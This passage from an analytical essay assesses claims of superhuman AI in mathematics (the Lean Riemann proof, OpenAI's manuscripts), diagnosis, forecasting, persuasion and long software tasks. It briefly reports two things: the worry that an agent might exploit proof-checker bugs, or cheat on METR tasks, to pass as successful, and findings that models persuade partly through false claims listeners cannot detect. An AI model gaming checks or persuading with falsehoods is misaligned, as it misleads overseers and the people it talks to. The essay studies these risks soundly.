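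We have only Alpöge's account of who did what, and he works for the company that makes Claude. But he is generous to Claude and frank about his own limits, and his account is plausible. He supplied the direction and the analogy, and Claude did most of the technical work of turning them into a proof.

Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and nearly all are wrong. Alpöge also published only code, not a paper. However, the proof's correctness doesn't depend on his account. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked four things to certify the proof.

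1. The code has to aim at the right statement. It used the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted.
2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same raw proof.
3. The theorem it proves has to be that statement and not something that merely looks like it. Two independent programs compared them and found an exact match.
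4. Every step has to be valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The last check needed more than one program because checkers have bugs, and by 2026 AI had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has never seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. He nevertheless built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and finished it just in time for the last check.

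Checking the proofs took far less time than reading them. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one independent checker finished the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no unproved assumption had been added.

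In late November, mathematicians were certain that the hypothesis was true, but hardly any could have explained why. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it reduces the central inequality to thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a 76,000-line version of the proof, more than 200 times shorter than the original.

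### OpenAI's October manuscripts

An expert steered the work on the Riemann proof, but OpenAI's model mostly worked without one. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

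| Outcome | Problems | Share of those attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Some progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| Fully solved | about 234 | 5.9% |

The success rate was only 9.3%, but nobody had solved these problems before. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which it made progress. That is at most about a month's pay for a university mathematician.

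According to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so nobody suggested a better approach partway through or told the model it was stuck. These results are good evidence that a model can complete a hard argument on its own, and much better evidence than the Riemann proof.

The evidence for independence has limits, though. People picked the problems, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell how many hints the other prompts contained. The most famous result, on the zeros of the zeta function, didn't come from the standard procedure and may have taken far more computing. The success rate also doesn't show what the model did with the other 3,600 or so problems. Mathematicians usually know when they have failed, but if the model often presented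 wrong proofs with confidence, a person or another program had to do a lot of sorting.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and that two others were withdrawn because they used its construction. Other results in the batch also depend on each other. For example, the model's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two of its other new results. Fourteen other proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

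None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, but Lean code doesn't guarantee that a manuscript is correct. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that around 45% of the manuscripts had some Lean code, but that nobody had yet tested all of it systematically. theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts about mathematics on Mastodon, highlighted the Xena post's count of 290 theorems with code. For about 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one manuscript proves a conjecture of Christer Lech that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed that it covered more.

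Mathematicians were still impressed. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of the zeta result as "complete science fiction". The model also solved two problems using a favourite trick of Roman Sauer's, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. He thought the two problems could hardly have been further apart. This is the sort of connection between subjects that Dwarkesh Patel had found missing in 2023.

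### Why mathematics moved first

A proof is either valid or it isn't, and a computer can find out which. This helps a company twice.

Automatic checking helps train models in mathematics. Developers give a model a problem, have it write many attempts, and run them through a checker. They then adjust the model's weights to make the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely. AlphaZero learned chess in much the same way.

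It helps again when the model is at work. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a prover succeeds 1% of the time, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one valid proof, and the checker can identify it. Without a checker, someone would have to find about three right answers among about 297 wrong ones. A prover that usually fails can therefore still be very useful if it can make many attempts. The same isn't true of a manager, because no program could have detected, for example, that Fable's poetry course was dull.

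The astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, offers a simpler explanation: mathematics follows formal rules, as chess does, so it was always going to suit machines that apply rules step by step. But computers could follow the rules of logic for decades without proving anything like the Riemann hypothesis. Each step allows vastly more valid moves than useful ones, and the hard part is choosing among them. More than half of OpenAI's manuscripts also came without any Lean code, so the model could evidently reason in ordinary mathematical prose. Frank is more convincing when he says that other sciences depend on experiments, which usually take far longer than running a checker.

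Checking is probably only part of the explanation. Mathematicians have also written down an enormous number of proofs, and AI companies wanted the prestige of solving famous problems. Software has the same advantages, and AI advanced quickly there too. For example, the copies of Claude that translated Bun used its existing tests as a guide. We should expect uneven progress if AI learns fastest where mistakes are easiest to catch.

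### Proving, conceiving and explaining

Proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026), a former research mathematician, describes a theorem in one of his old preprints that was "shockingly easy to prove". It was also easy to state, but it was hard to sense that something like it ought to be true and then find definitions that made it natural to say. One of those definitions later helped him settle a well-known conjecture, which did far more for his reputation. He thinks he was a much better mathematician when he wrote the definitions than when he settled the conjecture.

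Bessis complains that his profession rewards theorems but gives no credit for definitions. If he is right, AI has become superhuman at the work the profession rewards, which may be a poor measure of what mathematicians do.

Bessis published his essay in April 2026, before the most impressive results, some of which complicate his argument. OpenAI's model invented a new kind of code to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for most of her career, called it "some alien craziness" in a message that her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). The proof shows that the model can invent things, but not whether it can invent concepts that other people will want to use. It took years to find that out about Bessis's definitions.

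Moshkovitz found the paper's citations often irrelevant and the paper itself impossible to read without AI help. Yet when she asked Astra, an OpenAI model, for a clear version of two key claims, it assembled one from passages scattered throughout the paper. That suggests the poor explanation was partly due to a lack of effort. OpenAI has promised clearer explanations in future, and a model that can explain someone else's badly written paper should be able to write a better one.

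The AI models of 2026 were better at proving new theorems than at explaining or evaluating mathematics. The mathematician G. H. Hardy, whom Bessis quotes and dislikes, considered explaining and evaluating to be lesser work, writing that "exposition, criticism, appreciation, is work for second-rate minds."

In September 2026, 25 Fields medalists, including Terence Tao, published a declaration against how AI companies were treating famous problems. They accepted that AI could solve such problems, but in a passage that Frank quotes, they called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and warned that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy fertile ground. An open problem gives people a reason to develop new ideas. If the answer comes in a form nobody can read, that reason disappears and the ideas may never come.

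Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, say that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally. They like the plan to translate all of mathematics into Lean in principle, but fear that doing it badly and in a hurry would cause lasting damage. A proof checker can verify that each piece of such a library is valid, but not that the library is worth having.

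Choosing what to work on is the ability with the least evidence either way. People selected OpenAI's 4,000 problems, and Alpöge had dreamed of the Riemann hypothesis since childhood. Claude's result in August comes closest to an exception. Claude had been given a different problem, but it found something new, offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. That is a small sign of initiative, though still a long way from founding a new field.

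### Whether to call it superhuman

Whether AI is superhuman at mathematics depends on the baseline. OpenAI's model made progress on 372 problems across most areas of the subject, which no single mathematician could have done in any amount of time, so it was superhuman compared with any individual. The profession as a whole is a harder baseline, and it had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. But Alpöge and Claude proved it together, so the proof is evidence about a partnership between a human and an AI, like the teams of chess players and programs that followed Deep Blue.

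Whether AI is superhuman at mathematics also depends on the task. In July 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt limited his statement about superhuman AI to some mathematical tasks. Results since then have greatly expanded that set, which now clearly includes proving hard theorems that someone has already stated precisely, but doesn't yet include deciding which theorems are worth stating. The models could draw on the entire human literature, though so can any mathematician with access to a library.

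Aaronson is impatient with such qualifications. He recalls that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed on the warning signs that should precede dangerous AI. One was AI solving the Millennium Problems, seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a million-dollar prize, and they would have agreed that this was the time to panic. Now that it has happened, he says, people invent reasons why it doesn't count. He thinks the singularity, the point at which AI transforms everything, has already begun but is "wildly unevenly distributed". For example, he still unloads his own dishwasher, but he expects that nobody will ever again need him to prove a theorem.

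Frank concluded from the same results that superintelligence was "not even close". He and Aaronson disagree less about what AI can do than about what that implies. Aaronson is right that people shouldn't quietly drop a test once AI passes it. But mathematics, like chess, may need less general intelligence than people supposed. If so, people should say openly that the old test was bad and name a new one in advance.

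### What the proofs imply for the order

AI has achieved a mathematical feat that many people expected to require general intelligence, while its other abilities still lag. This settles the second of the three things people mean when they ask whether AI can be superhuman before it is human-level, at least for one important field. It doesn't mean that superintelligence has arrived before AGI, because skill at proofs alone is neither.

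Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that Mollick judged another version of it to be only "almost" AGI. Unlike Deep Blue, Claude is a general-purpose model, so the result shows, as chess could not, that a system with broad abilities can be exceptionally strong in one area without reaching human level in everything else.

If checking is the main reason, AI should next surpass the best people in fields where mistakes are quick and easy to find. AI research includes plenty of such work, but some AI research resembles Alpöge's part in the proof. He had to decide which of many half-formed analogies to spend the next six weeks on, and no proof checker could have helped him make that choice on 6 October.

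## Disputed claims in medicine, forecasting and persuasion

People have described AI as superhuman at diagnosing illness, predicting events and changing minds, as well as at mathematics. These claims are harder to judge than a mathematical proof because the results depend heavily on how researchers compare AI with humans.

### How to test a superhuman claim

Anyone who reads that AI has outperformed people at a task should ask five questions.

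1. Who were the people? Beating volunteers from the internet is much easier than beating the best specialists.
2. How much time did they have, and could they use the tools they normally work with?
3. Were the cases new to the AI, or could it have found the answers in its training data or through a search?
4. Who judged the answers, and did the judges know which ones came from AI?
5. How bad were the worst errors? A doctor who is right slightly less often may still be safer if the mistakes do less harm.

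Some earlier claims of superhuman performance rested on weak comparisons with people. By 2023, specialised programs were outscoring people on well-known tests of language understanding, and some researchers considered the tasks solved. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined how the test makers had measured human performance. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten tasks, the human baseline ranked eighth, and the best programs beat it on six tasks. But the programs answered every question, while people answered only a sample on almost every task.

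On BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task made up of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test, and got 89% right. One of the leading programs got 92.4% on the whole test. The margin of error for a score of $p$ on $n$ questions is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 6 percentage points for the people here. Their true score could be anywhere from 83 to 95%, so the result doesn't show that the program was better.

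The people also sometimes had little reason to try hard. Workers on one reading task, for example, earned $3.60 an hour. And some of the official answers were wrong. One passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but according to the answer key, washing your hair with it is bad. A careful reader loses the point on such a question, but a program trained on similar questions can learn patterns that lead it to the official answer.

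Declerck and colleagues contrast all this with chess, where Deep Blue had to play Kasparov.

### Medicine

In June 2025, King and Nori announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that a Microsoft system could correctly diagnose up to 85% of a set of difficult cases, more than four times the rate of experienced doctors. Their title uses "superintelligence" much more loosely than Bostrom did, because a system that outperformed every doctor could still perform very badly outside medicine.

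*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test behind the announcement, which used 304 puzzling cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published to teach doctors. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies the answers. If the doctor or AI orders a test that the patient never had, the model invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant.

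A second language model graded each diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counted as correct, since the patient would then get largely the right treatment. Microsoft's own doctors checked 112 of these verdicts and disagreed with five, mostly because the model had been too strict.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of the likeliest diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to unnecessary expense and one checks for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, suspected antibiotics as the cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong after spending $3,431. MAI-DxO, running on the same model, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

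| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The scaffold mostly saved money. Nearly all of the lead over the doctors came from the underlying model, which anyone could use.

The weakest part of the comparison is the choice of doctors and the conditions they worked under. The 21 doctors had a median of 12 years' experience, but 17 worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists. Microsoft told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online medical information, because they could have found the published cases that way. They spent about 12 minutes on each case. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that such conditions strip away the complexity of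 real practice, where doctors have textbooks and imaging resources. A family doctor would also normally refer patients like these to a specialist. Nori and colleagues concede most of this, and ask whether AI should be compared with a single doctor or a whole hospital team.

The restrictions probably don't explain the whole gap, since even the best of the 21 doctors got only 41% right. Memorised answers don't explain it either, because the AI did about as well on the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended.

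A revised version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, addressed part of the objection. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that doctors who could consult reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1% of the journal's cases, compared with 83.2% for MAI-DxO. If these doctors were otherwise similar to the first group, access to reference materials nearly doubled their accuracy and cut the AI's advantage from about four times to 2.3 times. On 325 added emergency department records, MAI-DxO was correct 80.3% of the time and the doctors 46.8%, so the advantage was smaller still on cases not chosen for being puzzling. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the doctors still weren't specialists working together.

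None of the patients in the journal's cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so those cases can't show how often the AI finds diseases that aren't there. That matters a great deal in ordinary practice, where serious illness is rare. Suppose 1 in 100 patients with persistent headaches has a dangerous disease, and an AI detects 83% of those but also wrongly reports the disease in 5% of the others. The share of its alarms that are correct is

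$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.83}{0.01 \times 0.83 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 14\%$$

so six out of every seven alarms would be false. The 5% is invented, but a system could have a far worse rate than that and still score 83% on the journal's cases.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's early reasoning models and reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". The word "superhuman" no longer appeared in the title or abstract when *Science* published the work as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026).

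The results themselves had hardly changed, and they were uneven from the start. On five cases about managing a patient, the model's median score was 89%, while doctors with their usual resources scored 34%. On six classic diagnostic cases, the model scored 97% and doctors 74%, but with so few cases the difference could have been chance. The researchers also measured how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses each list included, meaning the illnesses that do the most harm when overlooked. The model's median was 92%, not significantly better than the doctors', so it had no clear lead on the measure closest to the fifth question, about worst errors.

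The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The model and two senior doctors each suggested diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay, using the information available at the time. Two other doctors graded the suggestions without being told their source, which they could rarely guess.

| Stage | o1 model | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
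| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over the first doctor was widest on arrival, when there was least information. By admission, it was only two patients, 62 to 60. Two doctors are also a very small baseline, and Fortune (2026) describes them as specialists in internal medicine, so they weren't doing their usual job. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency decisions are often more about who needs treatment first and where to send them than about the exact diagnosis. A doctor at the bedside can also see and hear how distressed a patient is, which the written record may not convey.

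Only a study with live patients can test that. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, at a primary care practice. AMIE interviewed patients with urgent concerns by text and suggested possible diagnoses to them. Its diagnoses and treatment plans were about as good overall as those of the practice's doctors, even though it couldn't see the patients' medical records. That is impressive, but it doesn't show that AMIE outperforms doctors. AMIE is also a different system from Microsoft's, so we can't say how much of the fourfold lead would remain in a real clinic.

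*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) found that models don't reliably revise their assessment of a patient as the evidence changes. Making such revisions is a large part of a hospital doctor's work. A review, *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), argues that language models aren't yet safe enough to support clinical decisions autonomously.

The strongest evidence that AI is better than clinicians would be healthier patients. But *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that the outcomes patients care about most, such as survival, depend on much besides the AI. Trials also often test whether AI helps clinicians, which doesn't show whether it is better than they are. For example, Kim (2026), in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, describes a clinic in Nairobi where the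 staff used AI to check their own work.

AI is therefore clearly better at diagnosis than generalists who work alone from written information, but that is a weak baseline for calling it superhuman. It remains unproven that AI outperforms specialists who can examine the patient and consult each other, or that patients would be healthier if AI replaced those specialists.

### Forecasting

Forecasts seem easier to judge than diagnoses, because events settle who was right. Researchers usually score them with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event a probability $p$, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score for that question is

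$$(p-o)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who gives a 90% probability to an event that happens scores 0.01 on that question. The hardest human baseline to beat is superforecasters, who have consistently outperformed other people in forecasting tournaments.

In 2024, the Center for AI Safety claimed that it had built a superhuman forecaster. Critics objected that information about the answers could have leaked into the test. Researchers like to use questions about the past because the results are available immediately, but such questions make leaks hard to avoid. The model may have learned the outcome in training, or its search tool may find an article updated after the event. For example, an old news story about a minister's troubles might carry a new link to a story about the resignation.

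Even a modest leak can produce a superhuman result. Suppose a system's true Brier score is $B$, but it knows the answers to a fraction $l$ of the questions and scores almost zero on those. Its measured score is then

$$(1-l)B$$

A system with a true score of 0.122 would score 0.096 if the answers to only 21% of the questions leaked. Superforecasters also scored 0.096 on ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions. The surest way to prevent leaks is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes.

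*Foresight Arena* (2026) gives some older ForecastBench results, from the time of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 |
| General public | about 0.121 |
| Best models, given the crowd's forecast on market questions | about 0.122 |
| Best models without it | 0.136 |

The models forecast about as well as the public when they could see a human crowd's predictions, and somewhat worse when they couldn't. The better score is partly due to the crowd, because a model could have achieved much of it by copying those predictions. Combining models helped. In a three-month tournament, the pooled forecasts of twelve models were statistically indistinguishable from those of a crowd of 925 people.

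By November 2025, the gap to superforecasters had narrowed further. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches for news before making a prediction, and reports that it was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. The best earlier system had scored 0.107 on one set of questions, worse than the superforecasters' 0.074. The comparison was demanding because the human forecast was the median of about eight superforecasters' answers, which is usually better than one person's. But the paper also calls ForecastBench relatively easy.

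"Statistically indistinguishable" doesn't mean equal, either. If the difference between two forecasters' scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15, the margin of error on their average difference over $n$ questions is

$$\frac{1.96 \times 0.15}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 300 questions, that is about 0.017. Such a test would probably detect a gap as large as the earlier one between superforecasters and the best models, but it could easily miss a gap of 0.01. The standard deviation is invented, but for any real test, some gaps are too small to detect. Even an exact tie with the best people wouldn't be a superhuman result.

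*Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, a research review from September 2026, is less favourable to AI. It concludes that larger models, and models trained on prediction markets, had narrowed the gap with superforecasters but not closed it. It also cites a study of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, in which leading models were systematically overconfident. Most did worse than someone would have by looking up how often such events usually happen.

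Superhuman forecasting is unproven. The research in that review dates from 2025 or earlier, and the models of late 2026 are much more capable, so one of them may already be better than any superforecaster. Testing this is slow, because nobody can verify a forecast about next summer until next summer, and by then companies will have released newer models.

### Persuasion

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a post on 25 October 2023 (reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*) that AI would probably surpass people at persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He added that this might have some very strange outcomes. He was comparing superhuman persuasion with superhuman general intelligence, so human-level general AI could arrive before either without contradicting him.

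The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) said that 2025 had proved Altman right. The experiments published by then were less decisive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI was at least as persuasive as people in some studies and less persuasive in others, and that much of the difference depended on context. The results favouring AI included a study of GPT-4 by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, and *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) by Liu, Salvi and colleagues. In both, the human persuaders were ordinary people recruited online rather than experts, though the second study paid them for success, which makes people try harder.

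*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, compared 19 AI models with each other on 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive and better prompts up to 27%. Both mattered more than a model's size or tailoring its arguments to the listener. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

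### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against stronger human persuaders than earlier studies had. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. They measured persuasion as the change in agreement relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic.

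| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The first row uses the same weak baseline as the earlier studies, which makes AI's lead look nearly twice as large as in the last row. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for a top prize of £1,000 plus a bonus for each conversation. AI still won by a wide margin. Among people who had opposed the position beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

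A few people could have been more persuasive than AI even if the average person was not, so the researchers also estimated each persuader's effect separately. The highest of the 318 estimates was 4 points below AI's.

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours using a tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation but weren't significantly more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

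Limiting the AI to messages of about the debaters' length and speed worked much better. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54.

AI is probably more persuasive because it fits more facts into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. AI's superhuman persuasion, like its translation of Bun, therefore depends heavily on speed. At human speed, it is about as persuasive as a champion debater with coaching and still far more persuasive than most people.

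Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI-written text, and they also prevented the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. The researchers acknowledge that the interface may have slowed people down. Professional campaigners could normally paste in prepared answers, so if AI's lead comes mainly from speed, a team with a good library of such answers might close some of it.

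### Persuasion and accuracy

A persuasive argument can be inaccurate. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they thought their partner had made things up, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

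Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. An AI can therefore be superhuman at persuasion without leaving people better informed than a human persuader would. A company that wanted its model to persuade only with true statements would have to ensure this itself, because listeners wouldn't notice the false ones.

### From one conversation to a campaign

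People can agree with something on a survey without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment involved money. After talking to AI or to a canvasser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to AI increased it by 21 pence. AI's lead was proportionally larger than in any of the opinion experiments, though giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than changing a vote or setting up a monthly donation.

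Most of the effect on opinions had worn off when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. When people got a new £1 bonus, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

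AI has been shown to be more persuasive than humans, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, in a single text conversation between strangers. In that limited sense Altman was right, since AI reached this level before superintelligence and before there was agreement that AGI existed. Superhuman persuasion remains unproven in speech, face to face, and between people who already trust each other. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

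It is also unproven that AI could run a persuasive campaign over several months. Repeated conversations might keep the effect from fading or even increase it, but the experiments weren't designed to test this. Sustained persuasion could also happen without a campaign, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. According to the summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman worries more about AI persuading people accidentally than about an intentional takeover.

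A deliberate campaign takes more than good conversations. Reaching many people can matter more than how persuasive each message is, and the platforms that connect campaigners with voters can block AI. Someone also has to decide whom to contact, notice when an argument stops working months into the campaign, and respond when opponents change their arguments. AI did none of these tasks in the experiments. The debaters chose the issues, the researchers recruited the audience, and every conversation ended within ten turns.

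## How far AI lags at long projects

People usually assume AI is still below human level at work such as a months-long persuasion campaign. If they are right, weakness at long projects could keep AI short of AGI long after it has surpassed the best mathematicians. Otherwise, AGI may be closer than AI's other weaknesses suggest.

A six-month project is hard for several reasons. It has more steps than a one-day task, so more can go wrong. It may take weeks to find out whether an early decision was a good one. People also learn as they go, so they are usually much better at the job by the sixth month than in the first. AI could lag because of the length, the slow feedback or the need to learn, and each problem would take a different kind of progress to fix.

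### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the best-known measure of how well AI handles long tasks, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed, and relies on experts' estimates where it has no good timings. A model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. By January 2026, METR (2026) had 228 tasks. It fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

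$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. Since $p(h)$ is one half, $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, though people often misread it as how long a model can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A set of 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could solve them at the same time. METR wants tasks that are harder to split, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

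METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. They require no knowledge of a particular company, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, though those were the models of early 2025.

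Horizons also vary widely between fields. METR (2026) found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but those for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models had poor vision. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

### METR's November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy to tell the best models apart. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once. METR, where Cotra works, estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published new measurements using much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

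*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days, or about 6.4 months, so recent growth is nearly twice as fast.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. METR treats human completion times as exact, although some come from only a few people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon measured at 40 hours, or one work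 week, could then really be 17 hours or 92 hours. The horizons also depend on METR's modelling choices, and those of recent models fell by up to 20% when METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March.

METR also ignores failed human attempts, which makes AI look worse. If two experts give up on a task and a third finishes it in five hours, the task is harder than "five hours" suggests. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, counting failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. A freelancer who knew nothing about a week-long project might well fail too, so completing half of such tasks isn't clearly below human level.

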